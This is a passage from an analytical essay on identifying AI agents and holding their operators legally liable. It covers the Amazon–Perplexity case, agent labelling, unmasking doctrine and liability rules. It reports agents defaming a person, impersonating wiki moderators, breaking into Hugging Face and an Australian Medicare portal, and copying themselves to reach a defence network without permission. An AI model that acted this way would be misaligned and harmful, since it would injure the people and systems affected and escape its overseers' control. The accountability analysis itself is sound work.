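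Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at the checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and show people more advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The accusation is plausible, since Amazon has a shopping assistant called Rufus and a feature called Buy For Me that shops across other brands, but Amazon could also have a real security concern.

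Amazon won a court order on 9 March 2026 that barred Perplexity's agents from its systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected there. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order eight days later, before it took effect.

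On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, and the judges held that the Assistant is a tool, so the customer is the one who gains access. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers just by sending instructions to the customer's computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using agents.

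The ruling is narrow. The judges stated, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If the users are the ones who gain access, they may also be the ones who break the terms.

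The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon had also just begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. US hacking law therefore does not currently stop Comet from shopping on Amazon without identifying itself, but the appeal did not settle whether a contract can require an agent to identify itself.

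Amazon already knew who was responsible for each order in the ordinary sense, because the customer had logged in and paid. It wanted to know whether software was placing the order, largely so that it could refuse. Perplexity did not label its agent because it wanted to avoid being refused. It would have had much less reason to hide its agent if Amazon had been willing to serve labelled agents on fair terms.

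### Whom a website would favour

The case shows why critics worry about gatekeeping. A shop that can recognise every agent can slow down a rival's agent, charge it more, or show it worse offers than the shop's own agent gets. EFF objects that Amazon's reading of the hacking law would give companies a veto over the tools people use to read public web pages.

Researchers have a particular reason to avoid labels, because a shop that can identify an investigator's agent could show it better results than ordinary customers see. EFF's brief cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into how Amazon's software chose which products to promote. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) also warns that liability for using automated tools would discourage journalism and research.

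The companies that check signatures could become gatekeepers too. Cloudflare checks them for many websites, so an agent service it doesn't recognise might have trouble on many sites at once. The engineers who planned the IETF's work on Web Bot Auth wanted to avoid new "choke points" and barriers to newcomers. An open standard helps because any service can publish a key without permission, but websites don't have to accept that key.

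A law could separate identification from permission. For example, it could require shopping agents to identify themselves and forbid large shops from refusing them except for security reasons. Courts would then have to decide which security reasons were genuine. Goldman observes that website owners need some power to fend off attacks but will claim more than they need.

### What an identifier can reveal about its user

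Identifiers can make people easier to track. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An agent that passes on its full instructions could reveal the condition, the budget and the interview, while someone watching an ordinary browser might learn only that the person visited several airlines' websites.

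The risk depends on the kind of identifier. A Web Bot Auth signature reveals little about Ana, because she shares it with all the hosting company's other customers. A delegation token that contains a lasting code for her is much riskier, because different services could use the code to compare their records. This seems possible with AgentKit.

Using a different code for each website, as World ID does with its nullifiers, would prevent the simplest form of tracking. The agent could also send each service only the limits relevant to it, so that the airline learns the travel dates but not the reason for the trip. The hosting company would still have all of this information, so, like the remailer operators, it must choose whether to keep a record linking the codes to its customers.

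### Copied and altered agents

An identifier can also end up with an agent other than the one it describes. An operator can copy a signing key along with the agent, and a thief can use a stolen key to sign requests from a different agent. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware, for example with a key that can't leave a particular chip. This prevents people from copying the key, but the chip may still sign for whatever software the operator runs.

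*Who is the 'I' in AI* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly replaces that model with a malicious one. The paper proposes an identifier that combines a fingerprint of the model's files, measurements of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a link to a responsible human. If the behaviour no longer matched the declared model, a website could refuse the agent even though its key was still valid.

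The behavioural check is the doubtful part because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model can respond differently to the same input, so its behaviour is not as stable a reference as a fingerprint. A strict check would reject honest agents whose responses varied, while a lenient one might miss a careful model swap. Many harmful acts also need no swap, and the agent behind "Lena Brandt" was running the model its operator had chosen.

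Identifying marks and safeguards that developers build into models are fragile too. Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple editing can remove watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output. They also describe experiments in which retraining downloadable models on fewer than 100 examples undid attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from them. An operator who wants to remove an identifier that depends on the model's developer can therefore probably do so.

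### Treating unlabelled agents more strictly

All these schemes are weakened by the fact that only honest operators will label their agents. Supporters can reply that websites don't need hostile agents to cooperate. If most legitimate agents carry labels, a website can let those in and delay, charge or block the rest. The operator of a spam agent must then either accept worse treatment or obtain a label that the website can later block.

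This would work well if websites could reliably recognise unlabelled agents, but a person using an ordinary browser has no label either. Suppose a forum gets 100,000 unlabelled visitors in a week, of whom 2,000 are agents. Its detection software catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 3% of the people:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled visitors | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Flagged as agents | 1,800 | 2,940 |
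| Not flagged | 200 | 95,060 |

About 62% of the flagged visitors are people, even though the software classifies almost all visitors correctly. Tor users are probably overrepresented among them because they share addresses. People who block tracking or use software to help with a disability may also look unusual. The 200 agents that pass unnoticed get the same treatment as people, and their operators can learn from the 1,800 that were flagged.

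How much this matters depends on what the forum does next. A short delay holds up a wrongly flagged person for a few seconds, but a ban might stop a dissident from publishing at all. Restricting only posting, as Wikipedia does with Tor users, would not help the dissident, who needs to post.

The choice is easier for a shop because its customers already provide a payment method and usually an address. Requiring agents to carry labels at the checkout would therefore expose few people who are now anonymous, and it would help with disputes over what a customer authorised. It would mainly shut out small operators whose labels the shop doesn't trust and researchers who need to look like ordinary customers.

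Forums face a difficult choice about which labels to accept. If a forum accepts a key from any domain, a dissident's agent can carry a label without revealing the dissident's name, but the marketer behind Tessa Quill can register a new domain whenever the forum blocks the old one. If it accepts only keys from companies it knows, both the marketer and the dissident have to find a company willing to vouch for their agents. The anonymous credentials that Mozilla and others are developing might give the dissident's agent another way to gain access, but they wouldn't show the forum who was responsible for the agent.

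## Tracing an unidentified agent and holding its operator liable

An agent whose label doesn't identify its operator may still leave records that do. The injured party has to get those records from several companies, most of which will require a court order, and then show that the person the records identify is legally responsible for what the agent did.

### From an account to a defendant

Suppose the rival firm in the water-filter example knows only that "Tessa Quill" told a home-repair forum that its filters leach lead. In the United States, the firm can sue "John Doe", a stand-in for the unknown defendant, and ask the court for permission to demand records. If everything goes well, the search might proceed like this:

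1. The firm asks the forum to preserve its logs, which many sites delete within months.
2. Under a court order, the forum hands over the sign-up e-mail address, the times of the posts and the IP address they came from.
3. The IP address belongs to a company that rents out servers. Under a second order, this company looks up which customer was using the server at the time.
4. The customer gave a false name but paid by card. Under a third order, the card issuer names the marketer.
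5. The marketer's accounts show payments to a model provider. The provider's logs may show whether the marketer told the agent to attack the rival.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Forum | When and from where the agent posted | Tor, a disposable e-mail address, deleted logs |
| Connection | Internet provider or server company | Which customer used the address | A shared connection, a hijacked computer, a company abroad that ignores the order |
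| Model use | Model provider | What the agent received and wrote, and who paid | A downloaded model, several providers, a reseller in between |
| Payment | Bank, card issuer or cryptocurrency exchange | A legal name | A stolen or prepaid card, a borrowed identity |
| Instructions and edits | Operator | How much the operator knew and controlled | Deletion |

If the firm has an 80% chance of success at each of four links, its chance of identifying the operator is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A second route with the same odds would raise this to about 65% if the two were independent. They seldom are, because an operator who rents a server under a false name has probably also made the payment card hard to trace.

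If the operator runs a downloaded model at home, no model provider is involved, but the agent still has to connect to the forum from somewhere, so the operator may be just as easy to find. The firm mainly loses independent evidence of what the operator told the agent, since the only copy of those instructions may be on the operator's own computer.

A different problem arises when an operator uses several providers, as MJ Rathbun's did. A court is unlikely to let the firm demand records from one provider after another until it finds the right ones. A provider could search its logs for the exact wording of the post, but it would have to search every customer's text. Federal law generally stops American e-mail services from giving a private litigant the content of a customer's messages, though they can disclose the customer's name. It is less clear whether this rule covers a customer's instructions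 to an AI model.

### What a court asks before it unmasks a speaker

American courts don't grant unmasking orders automatically, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state's elections commission fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that an author's choice to leave out their name is part of the freedom of speech. It also accepted that a state may punish fraud and libel directly. The Court didn't explain how a libel victim can find out whom to sue, so lower courts had to work that out.

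Dendrite International, a software company, sued several people over posts on a Yahoo message board. One poster had accused it of changing its accounting to make its earnings look better. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeal court refused to unmask this poster because the company had not shown that the posts harmed it. The court set out what should happen in such cases:

1. The plaintiff tries to notify the poster, for example with a message on the same board, and allows time for a reply.
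2. The plaintiff identifies the exact statements at issue.
3. The plaintiff shows that the claim is legally valid and produces evidence for each part of it.
4. The court weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Patrick Cahill, a town councillor in Delaware, sued an anonymous poster who had called him paranoid. He had already obtained the poster's IP address from the website's owner and needed the internet provider, Comcast, to name the customer. A lower court required only that he be suing in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court instead required him to notify the poster and produce enough evidence for a jury to find in his favour. It dropped the last step of the *Dendrite* test, a separate weighing of interests. Cahill lost because the court thought readers would take the remarks as opinion.

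Other American courts have adopted one of these tests or something in between, and some require less. The filter firm would probably pass either test. "These filters leach lead" is a factual claim, a laboratory can show that it is false, and a cancelled order would be evidence of harm. Scott Shambaugh would find it harder to pass over MJ Rathbun's post, because only the facts the agent invented could support a claim, not its opinions about his character and motives. He might also have to show damage to his reputation, which could be difficult because many readers knew that software had written the post.

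### Does the protection belong to the operator?

An agent has no constitutional rights, but its operator does, and the operator is the person an unmasking order would expose. The strength of the operator's claim to anonymity should depend on how much of the speech is theirs. A dissident who decides what to argue and has an agent write and post it is using a tool to speak. Someone who lets an agent choose its own targets and never reads the result has a much weaker claim to be the speaker.

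But a judge usually can't tell these people apart before seeing the records. Shambaugh himself thought there was a 20% chance that Rathbun's operator had ordered or approved the attack. If a rule denied protection to operators who hadn't taken part, the plaintiff would have to prove an operator's lack of involvement before getting the records, which are likely to be the only evidence of it. It seems safer to apply the ordinary test to every account. This puts fairly little extra burden on a plaintiff with a good case, because they would need most of the same evidence at trial anyway.

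An operator who opposes the order by arguing that the post is their own protected speech comes close to accepting responsibility for it, while one who says they never saw the post gives up much of the free-speech argument. A lawyer can make both arguments in the alternative, but a judge weighing interests under *Dendrite* might give little weight to the anonymity of an operator who never saw the post. That operator would still have some interest in privacy, since public anger can harm them more than a court can.

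Notice works badly when the account holder is an agent. A message posted under the disputed comment would reach the person running an ordinary account, but Rathbun's operator had told the agent to answer most comments without asking first. The agent might reply to the legal notice, perhaps with another blog post, and the operator might learn about the case only after the deadline. A court could reduce this risk by also requiring the hosting company or model provider to e-mail its customer.

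Proving fault is also difficult. A private person who sues for defamation generally has to prove at least carelessness, and a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An operator who never read the post had no belief about it. The *Cahill* court didn't require a public figure to prove the poster's state of mind at the unmasking stage, because that is very hard without knowing who the poster is. The same reasoning would let a plaintiff wait until after the unmasking to prove how the operator supervised the agent.

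### What outsiders could learn about OpenAI's agents

Investigators traced much agent activity to OpenAI in 2026 without a court order. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Names are weak evidence, because anyone can choose one, and these agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators. Some of their connections came through Tor or rented cloud servers, which almost anyone could have used.

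The better evidence came from OpenAI's own visits to the wiki, which publishes its visitors' IP addresses. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June and returned on only two later dates. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found the agents and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after the press had reported it. Even then, outsiders could see only what the agents had written on the wiki, not the reasoning in the company's logs that might explain their actions.

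Other investigators followed the agents to more than ten further websites. According to Reuters, they looked for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some IP addresses led to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Azure has many other customers, so an Azure address is weak evidence on its own but stronger when the text also matches. Reuters could not verify every claim.

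A team from the security firm Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours investigating the agents using only public data (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026, *Rogue Agents Investigation*). The team could reconstruct some of the activity because the agents had sent requests through web services that keep public reports, and web archives had preserved other requests. The team found that agents had reached unreleased test versions of several websites, including one belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. As far as the team knew, the data the agents retrieved there was already public. The team also found attempts to get non-public files from a climate research site and extra records from a US Education Department database, but no evidence that these had succeeded.

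Some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data elsewhere. They also started with a suspect, OpenAI, and finding out what its agents had done is considerably easier than finding out who runs an unknown agent. Someone who runs a single agent also won't leave thousands of posts to compare.

### When the operator finds out late

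OpenAI itself did not always know what its agents had done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the Hugging Face break-in to 11–13 July 2026. On 17 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, and told Hugging Face that day and the public the next.

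Australia's government waited much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
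| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the e-mail, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI e-mailed the agency 83 days after the breach and 29 days after recording the incident. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agent had read both public and non-public files. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact relatively minor because the data consisted of aggregate statistics, not individuals' medical records. A taskforce will examine whether the breach was illegal.

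No tracing method would have helped Services Australia in July, because nobody there was looking for a culprit, but a duty to report incidents might have. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and within two days in the worst cases. In September, Nolan found no comparable duty in US law. Reports to a regulator don't necessarily reach the injured party, however, and the EU rule doesn't cover hobbyists, who are unlikely to review old logs for harm that nobody has complained about.

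### Language models that identify people

Tracing the author of a pseudonymous account used to take a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do it for $1 to $4 per person. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised what each person had written, and asked an agent to find that person on the web.

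The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 targets, or 67% (its recall). It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to answer in the other cases, so 90% of its answers were right (its precision).

A second test began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised the accounts, and software picked the 100 summaries most similar to each profile. Another model chose the likeliest match or none, and a stronger model checked the choice. The researchers could set how confident the system had to be before it named anyone:

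| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of AI-written summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, with models choosing and checking | 54.2% | 45.1% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to careful users, because people who link their accounts to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide. When the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to pair the sets again, the method correctly matched only 2.8% of users at 99% precision. But people who write more are easier to find. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

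Precision also depends on how many of the people sought are in the database at all. If that share is π, then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W)

Suppose a system correctly names 45% of the people in its database, confuses 0.5% of them with someone else, and wrongly names somebody for 1% of the people who aren't in it. Its precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct. If everyone it searches for is in the database, precision is about 99%. If only one person in 100 is in the database, precision falls to 31%. Users can raise precision by requiring more confidence before accepting a name, but they will get fewer names. In their Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues could still identify about 9% of the users who had a match at 90% precision, even when only one person in 10,000 had one.

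They did not test the method on AI agents, and it would probably work less well on an agent's operator than on a person who writes their own posts. The method relies on what people reveal about their jobs, home towns and interests. An agent's posts mostly contain a model's prose and invented personal details, which may lead to nobody or to the wrong person. The statement that MJ Rathbun's operator wrote would be a better target, and a whistleblower's posts about her former workplace would be better still.

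The *Dendrite* and *Cahill* tests don't restrict this kind of tracing, because they apply only to someone who asks a court for help. A stalker or an employer who spends $4 on a search doesn't have to notify the poster, produce evidence or persuade a judge. Model providers could refuse such requests, but Lermen and colleagues doubt they can do so reliably, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. A court could at least treat a match as a lead that needs confirming with account or payment records, since even at 90% precision one match in ten is wrong.

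### Who should pay

Once a plaintiff has found the operator, it may still be unclear whether the operator has to pay. In August 2026, after agents had broken into several companies during tests, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, observed that nobody was quite sure who was liable if no human had told an agent to do it. Legislators and courts have several options:

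| Rule | What the injured party must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The operator was careless, and this caused the harm | The operator holds most of the evidence |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm | Careful operators pay too |
| Duties on model providers | The provider failed to keep records, check customers or act on a complaint | A downloaded model has no provider |
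| Duties on platforms | The platform ignored a valid complaint | Platforms may remove lawful posts to be safe |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that state law already makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill". Suppose that reading an agent's posts before publication would cost its operator $300 a month and reduce the monthly chance of a $50,000 harm from 2% to 0.5%. Reading them would prevent $750 of expected harm a month, so a court would have good reason to find an operator who didn't read them negligent. Rathbun's operator looks careless by this test, especially for leaving the agent running after hearing about the attack.

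Under strict liability, the operator would also pay for harm that happened despite the reading. The injured party wouldn't need the operator's instructions or logs, which helps if the operator has deleted them. Strict liability makes more sense for break-ins and damaged property than for speech. In American defamation cases, the Constitution requires some fault by the defendant, at least when the subject is of public concern.

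Strict liability deters only operators who expect a victim to find them and who have enough money to pay damages. If victims trace 30% of operators, reading the agent's posts saves an operator only $225 a month in expected damages, less than the $300 it costs. If victims always find the operator but the operator has only $5,000, reading the posts saves $75 a month. Compulsory insurance would help when operators can't pay, and insurers might insist on some supervision. It wouldn't help with operators who ignore the requirement to insure because they don't expect anyone to trace them.

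Model providers are easier to find than operators and usually have more money. A provider held liable for everything its customers' agents did would probably demand identity documents from all of them, including dissidents. A narrower duty to keep logs for a fixed period and suspend an agent after a credible complaint seems more proportionate, though the logs would give thieves and governments another set of records to seek. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is much less clear whether that protection covers a provider whose own model wrote the words.

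### The defence that California abolished

Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a response to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves. The law's wording is broad enough to cover a hobbyist running one agent as well as a large company.

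The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The marketer behind Tessa Quill could no longer use "the agent did it" as a defense, but could argue that nobody would expect an agent recommending filters to invent a story about lead. That argument is getting weaker, since agents have invented damaging claims in public. The filter company could blame the marketer, and might deny that it had "used" AI if it had only bought publicity.

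AB 316 would be useful against someone like Rathbun's operator, who denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh would not have to disprove that denial, but he would still have to prove the rest of his case. The law doesn't help a plaintiff find the operator.

### A company run by agents

Holding operators liable depends on thin identity, the link between an agent's action and a human. Arbel and colleagues argue that much harm would remain even if this link were perfect. They imagine a legal system in which, if a Wal-Mart employee committed murder, only Wal-Mart could be punished, not the employee. Wal-Mart can't watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee can decide not to kill. Operators likewise can't check every decision an agent makes without losing most of the benefit of using it.

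The law would therefore also need to influence agents directly, which requires thick identity, the kind that picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. In one of their examples, a household assistant starts 17 copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and a group of small open-source models, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. Even if the authorities knew which household was involved, they would struggle to determine which agent to punish or how many agents there had been.

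The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work roughly as follows:

1. An identifiable human registers the A-corp and owns it. It can hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued.
2. The owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can act for the A-corp.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions, such as buying things for up to $100.
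4. A shop checks an agent's permission against a public register before accepting an order.
5. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its money. The owner may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Thick identity is supposed to develop from this by itself. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so an AI manager has a reason to share these resources only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly lose their resources and disappear. Those that survive should behave like single agents with something to lose, and fines should affect them much as they affect ordinary companies.

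A shop would see which A-corp it was dealing with but, as with a car's number plate, would learn the owner's name only through a legal process. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an agent's car didn't choose to deal with that agent, a dishonest agent can lie about its registration, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are serving. They would require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses to check that those agents are registered.

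Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be mostly useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp's resources are at least visible and within a court's reach. They give a similar answer to the worry that an AI might behave well only until it had enough power to stop doing so. They also argue that sanctions can work on software without fear or desire, because a sanction only needs to change what a goal-directed system does. They add that governments could tax A-corps if they grew rich at people's expense.

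These replies are reasonable, but the scheme works only if losing an A-corp is expensive. Someone who could register one for a small fee, give it $50 and abandon it after a lawsuit would be in much the same position as someone with a disposable forum account. A large deposit would discourage this but, like other entry fees, would exclude poorer people. The selection process might also take years, and some A-corps would harm people before they failed.

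Certificates work better for purchases and contracts than for speech, because a shop can refuse an order that comes without one. MJ Rathbun needed no certificate to publish a blog post, and Shambaugh could not ask for one before the post harmed him.
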